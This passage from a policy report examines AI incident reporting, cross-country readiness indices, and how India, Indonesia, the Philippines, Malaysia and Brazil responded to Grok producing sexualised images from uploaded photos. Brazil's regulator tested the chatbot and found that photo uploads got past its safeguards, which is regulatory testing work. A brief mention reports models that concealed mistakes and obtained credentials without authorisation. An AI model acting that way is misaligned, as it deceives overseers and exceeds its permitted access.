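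A harder question is whether companies would have to report incidents. India's government advises regulators to avoid compliance-heavy requirements unless they are necessary. A voluntary database would be quicker to start, but the companies with the most to hide would probably report the least, and a careful company that reported its faults could look worse than a careless one that reported none. If India passes a dedicated AI law, it would be sensible to include a duty to report serious incidents.

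### A wrong recipe in Odia

Suppose a child in the eastern Indian state of Odisha has severe diarrhoea. His mother asks a foreign company's chatbot, in Odia, how to make a rehydration drink. The standard recipe is six level teaspoons of sugar and half a teaspoon of salt in a litre of clean water. The chatbot swaps the two amounts, which makes a drink about as salty as seawater. The child is taken to a district hospital, where a doctor asks what he has been drinking.

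Data breach rules do not help here. Nobody has lost or leaked any personal data, so the company has nothing to report to India's Data Protection Board.

Cyber rules come closer, because CERT-In's list of reportable incidents includes attacks on AI systems. If a hacker had tampered with the chatbot to make it give this recipe, the company would have to report the attack within six hours of noticing it. But the company's own training caused the mistake, so there is no attack to report. Whether the government hears of the case depends on the cause of the mistake, even though the harm to the child is the same.

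An AI incident rule modelled on the IIT Madras framework would cover the case, since a malfunction has injured someone. The mother could complain to the company and then at the national level. The doctor could file a citizen's report. The company might also have a duty to report, but only if regulators classified its chatbot as a high-risk public system and it knew about the case. Its record of the conversation, if it has one, probably ends with the recipe and contains no sign that the child fell ill.

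The doctor is therefore the person most likely to connect the illness with the chatbot, but would have no duty to report it unless the hospital itself used the system. A health ministry could make a report more likely, at little cost, by adding a question about AI advice to the form doctors use to report suspected side effects of medicines. India, like many countries, already has such a form.

After receiving a report, the ombudsman's staff could look for similar cases in other districts and ask the chatbot for the recipe 100 times in Odia and 100 times in English. If the chatbot swapped the amounts in eight of the Odia answers and none of the English ones, the company could hardly argue that the mother had misread the answer.

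Cambodia's authorities would be less likely to learn of such a case. When UNESCO assessed the country, its data protection and cybersecurity laws were still drafts. Three ministries monitor websites and social media for illegal content and can shut sites down, but they would not see a private conversation with a chatbot. Blocking the whole service would also be a drastic response to one wrong recipe.

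### Complaints and compensation

Suppose the child recovers, but the family wants the company to pay the hospital bill. The family needs a way to complain, a rule on who is liable, and access to the evidence. An incident report would not get the bill paid, because its purpose is to prevent the next case.

The Government of India acknowledges that users often lack accessible and effective ways to complain, and that it is not clear enough how liability should be divided among developers, deployers and users. Indian IT rules already provide for complaints about deepfakes and other synthetic content and for their quick removal, but these provisions don't fit a wrong answer, such as an incorrect recipe, that a user receives privately. The government recommends mandatory complaint procedures and asks companies to set them up voluntarily in the meantime.

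Raju and Ravindran's two-tier process would let a person appeal beyond the company to a national body, with independent reviews and human oversight. The national tier matters most when the company is abroad, since a user with a complaint otherwise has only the company's help page. The process would work better if the national body could demand the company's records, because users cannot find out how often a chatbot has made the same mistake.

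The Data Security Council of India, an industry body, released a discussion paper in October 2026 on who is liable when AI agents act independently and something goes wrong, according to Rediff's *DSCI Releases India-Focused AI Liability Guide For Agentic AI* (2026). The paper applies existing legal doctrines to systems with several suppliers. It is written for businesses, but clearer rules could also help injured people by making it harder for suppliers to blame one another.

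Indian specialists disagree about where binding rules should apply. In Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026), Srinivas Padmanabhuni, of the AI testing company AiEnsured, calls for an independent regulator that can investigate incidents, order fixes and delay releases. Chetan Mangalwedhe, founder of TalentiFi-X, would keep rules for models voluntary until an Indian lab trains a frontier model or a deployed system causes systemic harm. He would make rules binding where organisations deploy AI in areas such as hiring, credit and public services.

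Mangalwedhe's approach would spare Indian start-ups that only build on foreign models, and it works well if a hospital has put the chatbot on its website, because the hospital is then the deployer. In the Odisha case, however, there is no Indian organisation between the foreign company and the mother. For his approach to protect her, the law would have to treat the company as both developer and deployer.

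For Cambodia, UNESCO recommends liability and redress mechanisms specific to AI, but places them under a revision of the Criminal Code. Criminal law may suit deliberate misuse of AI, but it is less suitable for a family trying to recover a hospital bill from a company, because prosecutors may find no individual to charge. Cambodia's Civil Code already protects life, personal safety and health, so the family might have a general claim. However, it would struggle to prove the company's fault without any special way to obtain its records. The draft data protection law would not help, since it has no compensation scheme even for data breaches and does not apply to government bodies.

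### Relying on international databases

A small country might reasonably ask why it needs its own incident database when two are already free to search. The AI Incident Database (*Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*) lets anyone submit a case, and its numbering had reached 1,697 by September 2026. The OECD runs a monitor that gathers incidents from the news. Companies sell much the same models everywhere, so a failure in Brazil can be a useful warning in Namibia. A procurement officer in Windhoek could search for a product's past failures in an afternoon.

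Relying on them is harder to justify for failures specific to one language or country. The database's entry 1,697 concerns a former police officer in California who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing. That case became public through a prosecution and an account in English, and the wrong recipe in Odia would probably lead to neither. Even if someone submitted it, the database could not compel the company to respond, and nobody there would have a duty to visit the hospital.

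Media coverage also differs between countries. India has a large English-language press and active civil society groups. According to Global Voices' *India’s race to adopt AI sparks a deeper question* (2026), the legal services organisation SFLC.in published an overview of the country's AI and surveillance incidents in 2025, and the Internet Freedom Foundation had recorded more than 120 government contracts for facial recognition by 2024. International databases can draw on such work, but they are likely to miss more in countries such as Cambodia and Senegal, where much of the news is in Khmer, French or Wolof.

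The press in any country would struggle to discover some AI incidents. For example, Business Standard reported that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected model behaviour, including models that concealed mistakes and acquired credentials without authorisation. Laws in the EU and some US states require certain developers to report serious incidents to the authorities there, so other countries that use these developers' systems may depend on those authorities to share what they learn.

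A national office could collect local cases, check them and submit them in English to an international database, which it could also search when a new complaint arrives. Even a country with few AI specialists could begin with one or two people working on health and public services.

A government that doubts the need for such an office could first pay someone to read a year of local-language news for AI failures and check how many appear in the international databases. If most do, the country could rely on those databases for publicly reported cases and concentrate on getting reports from doctors, teachers and officials.

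## Surveys of officials and cross-country indices

UNESCO's country reports depend heavily on what a national team and its government chose to write down. Other researchers have surveyed officials or hired people outside government to score its policies. Their results are a useful but incomplete check on the reports, because most of them measure how well a government can use AI, and a ministry can use a great deal of AI without employing anyone who could test it.

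### What officials say about their own skills

The largest survey comes from Apolitical, an online learning platform for public servants. Apolitical (2026) reports that 5,000 public servants from 26 countries completed its AI Readiness Check in 2025. The check is a free, voluntary self-assessment that gives each person an individual result. Entarabi puts the total since the tool's launch in January 2025 at more than 8,000.

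The officials reported much more use than preparation. Apolitical found that 76% used generative AI, and that 70% of leaders said their organisations were running AI pilots or planned to within a year. Only 41% of leaders had a plan for buying AI systems, and 36% said their organisations were getting their data ready. Among "AI Implementers", who design and deliver AI in government, 26% said they were familiar with frameworks for ethical AI.

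Officials choose whether to take the check, so the sample probably contains too many AI enthusiasts. Suppose a ministry has 100 enthusiasts, of whom 90 use AI, and 900 other staff, of whom 300 do, so 39% of all staff use it. If half the enthusiasts and 5% of the others take the check, 60 of the 95 respondents, or 63%, will be users.

The same bias makes the low figures more believable. Officials interested enough to take an AI test are probably more likely than their colleagues to have read an ethics framework, so the true share of implementers who know one may be below 26%. This isn't certain, since some people take such a test because they feel behind. Apolitical also offers training, with support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm, so it has an interest in finding a skills gap.

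Global averages can hide large differences between countries in how much public servants use AI. According to Euronews (2026), a 2026 survey of public servants in ten countries found that nearly three-quarters used AI, but about 45% of those in France never used it at work. iAfrica reports that the researchers classed India as an "advanced" adopter and South Africa as an "uneven" one, and that only 18% of all respondents thought their government used AI very effectively.

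Much of this use happens without approval. In a survey of 60 economies, the World Bank's *How are governments using AI?* found that adoption was often informal and limited to individual tasks, and it warned about "shadow AI", tools that staff use without formal guidance. This weakens oversight because a health ministry, for example, cannot warn its staff that a chatbot gets doses wrong if it does not know they use it to draft patient leaflets.

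None of these surveys shows how many people at a regulator could run such a test. They cover public servants in general, and the implementers are the people whose work a regulator would examine.

### UNESCO's project with European regulators

In October 2023, UNESCO agreed with the European Commission and the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure (RDI) to study how countries should organise AI supervision under the EU's AI Act and UNESCO's Recommendation. The RDI's *Designing Institutional Frameworks for the Ethical Governance of AI in the Netherlands* (2023) describes the agreement. From December 2023 to December 2025, the project mapped supervisory practices in the EU and beyond, trained regulators and drew up recommendations.

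More than 700 civil servants from over 15 EU countries attended training in person, according to the European Commission's *Supervising Artificial Intelligence by Competent Authorities*. They worked through cases such as an algorithm that determines unemployment benefits and a chatbot for public services. The training also included a board game about AI supervision. Of the respondents, 97% said the training met their needs, and all said the case studies improved their understanding.

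Those percentages measure satisfaction. It is unclear whether participants learned skills such as checking a company's test results, because the Commission does not report testing them before and after the training. The project also mapped how authorities work, but the Commission's account of the results has no figures on regulators' staff or budgets, the information most clearly missing from the country reports.

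UNESCO's *Pathways on Capacity Building for AI Supervisory Authorities* (2025), which also came out of the project, collects essays by experts who attended a roundtable in Paris in May 2025. It offers advice from practitioners and researchers, not survey data. Most contributors work in Europe. One works for Brazil's data protection authority, but none represents an authority in the twelve countries.

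Kevin Zandermann of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, argues that AI regulators cannot simply copy the approach used in aviation or nuclear safety. Engineers can specify in advance what an aircraft should do and trace a fault to a part, but an AI system's behaviour depends on its training data, its users and the setting, and even its developers cannot fully predict it. He concludes that regulators need to watch how systems behave in use and interpret what they see, with help from outside experts and affected communities.

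His full model is expensive because it includes specialised monitoring units and continuous, real-time oversight, but he suggests introducing it in stages. A new supervisor could begin by naming someone to lead on oversight and building a structured library of past cases. Authorities with more capacity could add a monitoring unit and a network of outside experts, and only the most advanced would need real-time technology. Nobody appears to have tested the whole model, but a data protection commission with few staff could begin the first stage within weeks.

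### UNDP's national assessments

The UNDP assessments are the most similar to UNESCO's reports. They use a modular tool that the agency adapts to each country. In Montenegro, for example, its three parts covered the government as a user of AI, the government as an enabler of AI, and ethics (UNDP's *The Artificial Intelligence Landscape Assessment (AILA)* (2024)). The national ministry for public administration co-wrote the assessment, so the problem of governments helping to assess themselves applies here too.

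In its July 2026 synthesis of 26 assessments, UNDP argued that governments should think about readiness differently once AI is in use. A ministry may acquire AI through an existing vendor's software update before anyone has written a strategy. The useful questions are then which shortages are causing problems now and where the country depends on a supplier.

This is a good correction to UNESCO's questionnaire, which mostly establishes whether a law or policy exists. If a tax office's supplier adds a chatbot to software the office has used for ten years, the questions about special approval for buying AI might never apply, because the office didn't buy anything new. An assessor who started from the systems in use would find the chatbot.

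UNDP says its countries are not a representative sample. It also does not rank them or review them one by one, so the patterns it reports cannot confirm or contradict a finding about a particular country, such as Senegal. A companion study, UNDP's *Small States, Big Signals* (2026), draws on workshops and other meetings in eleven countries and territories and has the same limit.

### Policies on paper and policies in use

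The Global Index on Responsible AI comes closer to measuring oversight. For its second edition, the Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, hired one local expert in each of 135 countries. The experts collected more than 68,000 data points on laws and policies, the work of civil society and wider conditions. The average score was about 35 out of 100, with 55 in the Global North and 27 in the Global South, according to the center's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*.

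The experts recorded whether a country had a policy framework on each topic, such as transparency or children's rights, and separately looked for evidence that it was being carried out. They found such evidence in 55% of cases with an active framework, and in 45% of such cases in the Global South. Countries in the Global South had frameworks on an average of 4.7 topics, up from 2.5 in the first edition. These averages suggest that a typical country there was visibly carrying out its policy on about two topics.

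Even this probably overstates enforcement, because the Global Center on AI Governance accepts budgets, consultations and programmes as evidence of implementation, along with oversight bodies and monitoring. A government might therefore count as implementing its AI ethics guidelines because it held a consultation on them, without having inspected anyone.

In Africa, the experts found frameworks in 170 cases across 39 countries, and 21% of these frameworks were legally enforceable. Le360's *Africa's AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026) reports that 4.68% were fully binding. The two figures are compatible because the Le360 percentage includes topics on which a country has no framework, which make up 79.5% of the total.

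The index has limits as a check on UNESCO's reports. The Global Center on AI Governance based its indicators partly on UNESCO's Recommendation, so the two are not fully independent in what they assess. The scores may also depend on how thorough each local expert was. The data end on 30 September 2025, so they don't cover the data protection ordinance Bangladesh issued nine days later.

### The twelve countries in two indices

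Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, publishes the Government AI Readiness Index. For the 2025 edition, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) scored 195 countries on 69 indicators, grouped into six pillars, to assess how far a government can "harness AI to benefit the public". Oversight is part of this, mainly under governance and under resilience, which includes preparing for risks to safety and security. But the index also covers data centres, digital public services and the size of the AI industry.

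The table sets their results beside a finding from each country's UNESCO assessment. Scores are out of 100.

| Country | Rank | Policy capacity | Governance | Resilience | A finding from the UNESCO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 27 | 96.0 | 64.0 | 59.5 | Officials need routine AI training |
| Philippines | 43 | 84.5 | 83.3 | 58.2 | No single body aligns AI policies |
| Indonesia | 46 | 77.0 | 61.3 | 58.3 | Low research spending |
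| Chile | 50 | 92.5 | 53.5 | 56.5 | Weak enforcement of data protection in 2023 |
| Egypt | 52 | 100.0 | 67.5 | 61.1 | — |
| South Africa | 65 | 43.0 | 76.6 | 40.8 | 15% of people have basic digital skills |
| Kenya | 68 | 69.0 | 70.6 | 70.7 | Few rural people have internet access |
| Bangladesh | 75 | 69.0 | 63.9 | 29.6 | Limited computing capacity |
| Senegal | 96 | 61.0 | 63.4 | 36.5 | AI farming tools work badly in local languages |
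| Namibia | 110 | 19.5 | 52.9 | 47.2 | Policymakers lack AI expertise |
| Cambodia | 118 | 19.5 | 53.4 | 37.8 | No special procedure for regulators to request information about AI |
| Guatemala | 129 | 15.5 | 44.5 | 29.3 | — |

A dash means that published accounts of the report give no comparable finding.

The ranking is broadly plausible. Namibia and Cambodia were still drafting data protection laws when UNESCO assessed them, and they rank near the bottom. India has the most AI talent and ranks highest, although its governance score is lower than those of the Philippines, South Africa, Kenya and Egypt. That lower score fits with UNESCO's call for India to review the gaps in its laws.

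Oxford Insights and UNESCO clearly differ on the Philippines. Oxford Insights gives it the highest governance score of the twelve, slightly above that of the United States (82.5), whereas UNESCO described siloed policymaking and outdated legal frameworks. The difference may come from how Oxford Insights treats different kinds of rules. Iida and colleagues accept that some governments will regulate AI by law and others through "soft law", such as guidelines, and they do not want to favour either approach. The many guidelines and strategies issued by Philippine departments may therefore be enough for a good score.

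Chile fares very differently on the two indices. Its Oxford Insights governance score is almost the same as Cambodia's, even though Chile had passed a strong data protection law and Cambodia had none. On the Global Index on Responsible AI, Chile scores 61.9 and ranks 14th, ahead of the United States at 53.3. The Global Index score fits better with the legislation Chile has passed since its assessment.

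Kenya has the best resilience score of the twelve and ranks 18th in the world on that pillar, ahead of the Netherlands. It is also the only sub-Saharan African member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Yet the law firm CMS found no regulatory oversight of AI there, and the Global Center on AI Governance counts Kenya among the African countries with documented cases of AI that poses unacceptable risks. These findings may not conflict, since a country can prepare for future risks in its strategy and still have nobody to stop a harmful system today.

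Bangladesh has a worrying gap between its index scores for public sector adoption (82.8, the highest of the twelve countries) and resilience (29.6, the second lowest). If the scores are roughly right, its government is moving into digital services and AI faster than it is preparing for what may go wrong. UNESCO's finding that the country's policymakers needed more capacity is consistent with this.

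Small differences in rank mean very little. Oxford Insights published incorrect scores for its Government AI Readiness Index in December 2025 and replaced them in January. Telegraph.ng's *Nigeria ranks 72nd globally in 2025 government AI readiness index* had listed Kenya 65th and South Africa 67th. In the corrected table, South Africa is 65th and Kenya 68th. Cairo Governorate's *Egypt tops Africa in Oxford Insights Government AI Readiness Index 2025* reported that Egypt's communications ministry had announced a rank of 51st, but Egypt is now 52nd.

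### Why indices mislead

Indices meant to measure similar things often produce different results. In *Are we ready for AI?*, Levy Yeyati (2025) compared country scores from five well-known indices, including an earlier edition of the Oxford Insights one. The average correlation was 0.47, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none. When he added two more indices, one of them the first Global Index on Responsible AI, the average fell to 0.33. A correlation of 0.33 means that one index accounts for only about 11% of the variation in another. India's rank varied by 61 places across the seven indices.

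Some pairs of indices agreed closely, such as the Oxford Insights index and the International Monetary Fund's AI preparedness index, which had a correlation of 0.93. This correlation is weaker confirmation than it looks because both indices give higher scores to richer countries. Income per person, together with whether a country is in Latin America or the Caribbean, explained about 40% of the variation in each.

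Levy Yeyati says the indices disagree partly because they define readiness differently, rely on whatever data are available, lag behind the technology and judge very different countries by the same criteria. Governments also learn to "invest for the index". He cites Saudi Arabia, whose national strategy includes a goal of ranking in the top 15 in AI, and Latin American countries that published strategies in English to gain visibility but had hardly any budget to carry them out. Egypt may well deserve its perfect score for policy capacity, but writing a strategy is much easier than building a team of inspectors.

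*Case Studies of AI Policy Development in Africa* (Diallo, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how the 2022 Oxford Insights index treated Mauritius, Egypt, Kenya and Angola. One indicator, on open data, relied on a source that covered only 23 African states, and the other countries received a zero instead of a blank. A country that would score 60 on each of four equally weighted indicators would average 45 if missing data on one of them counted as zero.

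Like UNESCO's reports, an index can confuse "absent" with "not asked", but the confusion is harder to see in a score. In the 2025 Oxford Insights table, Bolivia and Suriname each score 0.00 for policy capacity, and the table alone does not show whether the researchers established that there was no policy or only found no evidence of one.

The errors run in both directions, so adding points to African scores would not fix them. Diallo and colleagues argue that the index scored Mauritius, the top African country in 2022, too high because its data protection law left the commissioner's powers of prosecution unclear. They argue that it scored Kenya too low, since the government had set up an AI task force, adopted a ten-year digital plan and ordered work on AI legislation. They think Angola's low rank, 163rd out of 181, was about right.

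Their case on Mauritius is persuasive on oversight because it concerns whether the authority can enforce the law. The case on Kenya is weaker because it rests mostly on plans, and three years after the government ordered the legislation, Kenya still has no AI law in force. A low governance score may have been more accurate, even if it didn't fully reflect the government's ambition.

Albayaydh and Flechais (2026), in *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth*, study cybersecurity assessments and raise a problem that applies to country reports as well as indices. Assessors have used one cybersecurity model more than 120 times in over 85 countries. They hold workshops with officials, regulators, companies and civil society groups, then place the country on a five-stage scale from "start-up" to "dynamic". The participants know about institutions but may have little idea whether people at home can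 use them. UNESCO assessments follow a very similar process and have the same weakness.

The two researchers call this the last-mile governance gap. They describe a household in Amman where a domestic worker does not know that a smart camera streams to a phone she has never seen. Jordan has a data protection law and a cybersecurity strategy, but she could not name an office that would hear her objection. People in her position may not understand the device, have any say over it, or be able to reach the authorities. A country can also score well for running an awareness campaign even if the campaign reached few people.

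Albayaydh and Flechais accept that a national assessment must focus on national institutions. They base their argument on experience conducting such assessments, earlier fieldwork in Jordan and studies from Kenya, China and elsewhere, and they checked it against fifteen published country reports. They did not collect new data, and much of their evidence concerns smart homes, so it does not show how large the gap is for chatbots. It does suggest a useful test, in which UNESCO's teams could ask a few dozen ordinary users where they would complain about an AI system.

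### What indices are still good for

Indices have advantages over country reports because they apply the same questions to every country, include countries that never volunteered for an assessment, and are published every year or two. Levy Yeyati thinks UNESCO's method captures more local detail but loses some comparability. He criticizes composite indices but still considers them useful as diagnostic dashboards.

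These indices are also most useful when people examine the component scores as well as the total. *What is the “Government AI Readiness Index”?*, from the Philippine state research institute PIDS, does this with the 2023 Oxford Insights index. The Philippines had perfect scores for its vision and its data protection laws, but had declined in infrastructure, human capital and how well its data represented the population. The institute recommended better broadband, more training and independent governance of open data.

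An index can also show whether a government has done better or worse than its economy would predict. World Bank researchers compared the IMF's scores with the complexity of each country's economy and found that Indonesia and India scored higher than predicted. Neither a plain ranking nor a report on a single country could show this.

The different kinds of evidence tend to agree when a country is very strong or very weak. According to TNO's *The Netherlands scores well on UNESCO recommendation for ethical use of AI*, UNESCO's report found that the country has robust legislation and transparency, including a central register of the algorithms used by government. Oxford Insights ranks the Netherlands fourth, and the Global Index on Responsible AI ranks it fifth. Most of the twelve countries are in the middle, where the evidence is least reliable.

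### Expertise, enforcement and incidents

The surveys, indices and country reports mostly show that governments are short of people who understand AI. The World Bank lists skills among the persistent barriers in the 60 economies it surveyed. According to Le360, Africa lacks specialists who can assess algorithmic systems and monitor compliance, which slows the implementation of existing rules. Rich countries have a milder version of the problem. In an OECD comparison of its members, 32 of 36 countries had training to support AI in government, but only 13 offered training on using AI in public services. Chile is the only one of the twelve that belongs to the OECD.

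The evidence on expertise is most mixed for India. Its public servants are among the leading users of AI in the ten-country survey, while UNESCO recommends mandatory, routine training for them. Heavy use and a need for training can coexist, since someone can use a chatbot every day without learning how to test it. The realistic cases in the European project suggest what more serious preparation looks like.

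The sources agree that policies are ahead of practice on enforcement, but they differ on which countries have strong governance. The Philippines and South Africa score very well with Oxford Insights, but UNESCO's findings and South Africa's withdrawn AI policy are less favorable. In these cases the country-level evidence deserves more weight because it concerns identifiable laws and institutions. A record of what a regulator has done is better still. Senegal's governance score of 63.4 is unremarkable, but its data protection commission publishes its inspections, and the Oxford Insights pillar descriptions don't mention inspections or fines.

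Evidence on incidents is the thinnest. Iida and colleagues found that 13 countries in sub-Saharan Africa promise in their strategies to monitor AI risks, but only four have a detailed method for assessing them. The Global Center on AI Governance found credible evidence that governments had misused AI in 35 of the 135 countries it assessed. Governments have little reason to disclose such cases, so independent local experts can fill a gap, but they can't replace a procedure that collects reports all year round.

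UNESCO's questionnaire for countries has no question about AI incidents, although its *Pathways* volume for regulators has a chapter on them. The next survey of regulators could ask each one how many reports of AI failures it received last year and what it did about them. Even an answer of "none" or "we don't know" would be more informative than a governance score.

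## How assessed countries have acted on AI models already in use

In January 2026, the governments of Indonesia, the Philippines, India and Brazil had to deal with Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, after users found that it would edit photographs to undress people, including children, on request. Indonesia, the Philippines and India have UNESCO country reports, and Brazil took part in the programme's first pilot. The four governments responded differently, which makes it possible to compare what they were able to do.

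### How many people use AI in these countries

In 2025, 42.1% of Kenyan internet users aged 16 and over had used ChatGPT in the past month, according to *Kenya tops global rankings for ChatGPT use* (Kanali, 2025). The figure is widely repeated as the share who used AI tools of any kind, including in Kambua's *Outpaced by Its Own Ambition*. A survey from late 2025 found that 97.5% of Kenya's online adults used some form of AI, the highest share among 54 economies. That survey also counted AI features inside other software, such as Microsoft Office, according to *Digital 2026 Mid-Year Global Update Report* (Kemp, 2026).

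Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) gives a much lower estimate of 8.7%, but as a share of all Kenyans aged 15 to 64, including those offline. If 35% of Kenyan adults were online, 42.1% of them would be about 15% of all adults. The rest of the gap may come from survey panels that attract keen internet users, or from Microsoft's method, which adjusts data from its own products and could miss people who only use a phone.

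Microsoft has the most useful figures for comparing countries. In early 2026, 14.1% of working-age people in Indonesia used generative AI, 17.6% in India, 19.1% in Brazil and 20.1% in the Philippines, against 17.8% worldwide. India's share is about 170 million people. Even Kenya's 8.7% is about 3 million, so a chatbot fault that affects one user in a thousand would affect roughly 3,000 Kenyans. These figures cover all generative AI, and probably far fewer people in each country used Grok.

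### Three countries block Grok

Elon Musk owns both X and xAI, the company that makes Grok. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that Grok generated more than 3 million sexualised images in the eleven days from 29 December 2025, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show minors (Dias 2026, *X Tried to Sidestep Brazil's Inquiry on AI Deepfakes*). On 8 January, xAI restricted image generation and editing to paying subscribers.

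Indonesia's communications ministry checked Grok before blocking it. Alexander Sabar, who supervises digital space at the ministry, said this initial check had found no adequate safeguards against making pornographic images from photographs, according to VOI's *Komdigi Speaks Out on the Abuse of AI Grok in X*. Officials could have established this by trying a few prompts or reading xAI's documentation. On 10 January the ministry blocked Grok and summoned X's representatives. Indonesia was the first country to do this, according to VnExpress' *Indonesia temporarily blocks access to Grok over sexualized images* (2026).

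The ministry began restoring access three weeks later, after X sent a written commitment to improve the service and prevent abuse. Sabar called the commitment "the basis for the evaluation, not the end of the monitoring process", as quoted in MARKETECH APAC's *Indonesia restores conditional access to Grok AI following X Corp commitment* (2026).

Malaysia, which is not one of the twelve countries, blocked Grok a day after Indonesia and left a clearer record of its reasons. Its communications regulator, MCMC, had sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January, citing section 233 of the country's communications act. The companies' replies relied mainly on users reporting bad images. MARKETECH APAC's *Malaysia orders temporary restriction on Grok AI over content safeguard concerns* (2026) reports that MCMC considered this inadequate because it did not address risks in the tool's design. That is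 a good objection, since the person in such an image has already been harmed by the time somebody reports it.

MCMC lifted the restriction on 23 January, two days after a meeting with X. The evidence it cited for the fix came from the company. MCMC's statement said that "X has confirmed that the required security measures have been implemented", according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026).

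The Philippine block was the shortest, lasting from 16 to 21 January. According to FEU Advocate's *PH restores Grok access after ban over AI-generated sexual content*, the telecoms commission told internet providers to block Grok, and the ICT secretary, Henry Aguda, said several laws had been broken and the government could not delay. The government treated the undressing function as a cybercrime involving the sexual exploitation of children.

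Accounts differ on when Philippine agencies examined Grok. Daily Tribune's *Grok AI back online in PHL after safety fixes* (2026) places a technical assessment by the cybercrime centre and the telecoms commission before the block. Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026) places it before the block was lifted. Both may be true, but only an assessment made after the block began could have checked the repair as well as the fault.

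### India orders X to clean up

India acted first and did not block anything. *'Remove AI-generated explicit content within 72 hours'; Central govt's ultimatum to X* (Kerala Kaumudi, 2026) reports that Priyanka Chaturvedi, a member of parliament, complained to the IT minister. On 2 January the IT ministry wrote to X's compliance officer in India, accusing X of neglecting its duties under the Information Technology Act and the 2021 IT Rules. It demanded that X remove unlawful content, act against the accounts responsible and report back within 72 hours.

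X asked for more time and got until 7 January. The ministry found X's response inadequate and asked what it had done about the images and how it would prevent a repeat, according to LexisNexis (2026). Government sources quoted by Storyboard18 said that by 11 January X had blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts. They also said that X had accepted its mistake and would not allow obscene images in future.

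These numbers concern images Grok had already made and the people who had asked for them. They don't measure how often Grok would still have produced such an image on 12 January. To learn this, the ministry would have needed to test Grok or obtain test results from xAI, and neither appears in the published accounts.

X has a compliance officer in India, which helped the ministry because it knew whom to write to and who would have to answer. The imaginary regulator in Arland had no such contact.

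### Brazil tests the chatbot

Brazil's data protection authority, ANPD, has given the most detailed account of an investigation. After the first press reports, it tested Grok from 9 to 16 January. Formal complaints followed from congresswoman Erika Hilton, the consumer group Idec, the children's charity Instituto Alana and the president's communications office. In its technical note, ANPD (2026) describes the tests in enough detail for another regulator to repeat them.

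The testers used free versions of the service. They first asked for explicit nude images of a named person without supplying a photograph. Grok generated the images but blurred them, blocked downloads and refused to remove the blur. It also refused to make such images of fictional people. From these tests alone, the testers might have concluded that the safeguards worked.

They then uploaded photographs of a member of their own unit and asked Grok to alter them. This time Grok put the person in different clothes and an intimate, sexualised setting. The testers used no images of children, real or synthetic. Even a small authority could run this exercise, since it took only a volunteer, some photographs and free access to the product. ANPD does not report how many attempts the testers made, so the note shows that Grok could fail but not how often.

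ANPD argued that a synthetic image of an identifiable person is personal data, so making one counts as processing that person's data. The people in the photographs had published them for other purposes, and X had no legal basis for turning the photographs into sexual images. This argument protects people who have never used X, as long as they are recognisable in the picture.

The note also contains a warning about relying on a company's own risk assessment. In an earlier investigation into the use of X users' data to train Grok, X had told ANPD that its safety team considered the overall risks minimal. The safeguards X described covered only text, because Grok had fewer functions at the time. X later added new functions, and ANPD concluded that the company may have underestimated the risks.

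On 20 January, ANPD, federal prosecutors and the national consumer secretariat jointly recommended that X stop Grok from generating such images. Dias reports that Idec considered the recommendation far too weak. X's Brazilian subsidiary replied that other companies ran Grok and that it had no technical or legal means to intervene.

The three authorities rejected this. Their preliminary tests still found failures, and on 11 February they ordered X to act or face daily fines. X had to prove within five business days that its measures worked and send monthly reports on the images and accounts it had removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority, Federal Public Prosecutors Office and National Consumer Secretariat*.

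X had reason to take the threat seriously. In 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court suspended the whole platform after Musk refused to comply with an order. It also held companies in the same group jointly liable and used the bank accounts of Starlink, Musk's satellite internet company, to pay fines.

### Brazil and Meta's training data

ANPD had also acted against a larger company before. In July 2024, after Idec asked it to intervene, ANPD ordered Meta to suspend a new privacy policy that allowed the company to train AI on data from its platforms. ANPD based the order on the data protection law and set a fine of 50,000 reais (about 9,000 US dollars) for each day of non-compliance, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy* (2024). Meta asked ANPD to reconsider, but ANPD upheld the order on 10 July and gave the company more time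 to show that it had complied.

ANPD lifted the ban on 30 August, 59 days after imposing it. Meta had agreed to notify Facebook and Instagram users, explain the training more precisely and tell people that they could object. It could still train on users' data. The fine was so small that the suspension and the prospect of harsher measures probably influenced Meta more.

ANPD could find this problem without testing a model because Meta had described its plans in a published policy. Part of the remedy was also easy to check, since anyone with a Facebook account could see whether the notification arrived. It is much harder to check whether Meta left out the posts of people who objected, because outsiders cannot see the training data.

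| Case | How the authority learned | Law | Own tests | What the company did | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, Grok | Complaint from a member of parliament | IT Act and rules | None described | Removed content and accounts | 9 days from letter to reported compliance |
| Indonesia, Grok | Public reports of misuse | Existing rules on online content | Initial check | Gave a written commitment | Blocked for 3 weeks |
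| Philippines, Grok | Public reports of misuse | Cybercrime and child protection law | Technical assessment, timing unclear | Promised to end image manipulation | Blocked for 5 days |
| Malaysia, Grok | Repeated misuse that the regulator documented | Communications act | None described | Confirmed new safeguards | Blocked for 12 days |
| Brazil, Grok | Press, then formal complaints | Data protection and consumer law | Yes, before and after the announced fix | Announced a worldwide block on such images | 33 days from first test to binding order |
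| Brazil, Meta | Consumer group and published policy | Data protection law | Not needed | Notified users and explained their right to object | 59 days |

### What blocking achieves

A country can block a website with very little knowledge of AI. The regulator sends internet providers a list of addresses, and the providers stop customers from reaching them. Trajano (2026), in *Grok*, attributes the speed of the three Southeast Asian governments partly to their experience of blocking sites over pornography, gambling or illegal sales, which meant they already had the legal tools and working routines. The European Union, which has far more specialists, opened its formal investigation on 26 January (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026), after the Philippines and Malaysia had already blocked and unblocked Grok.

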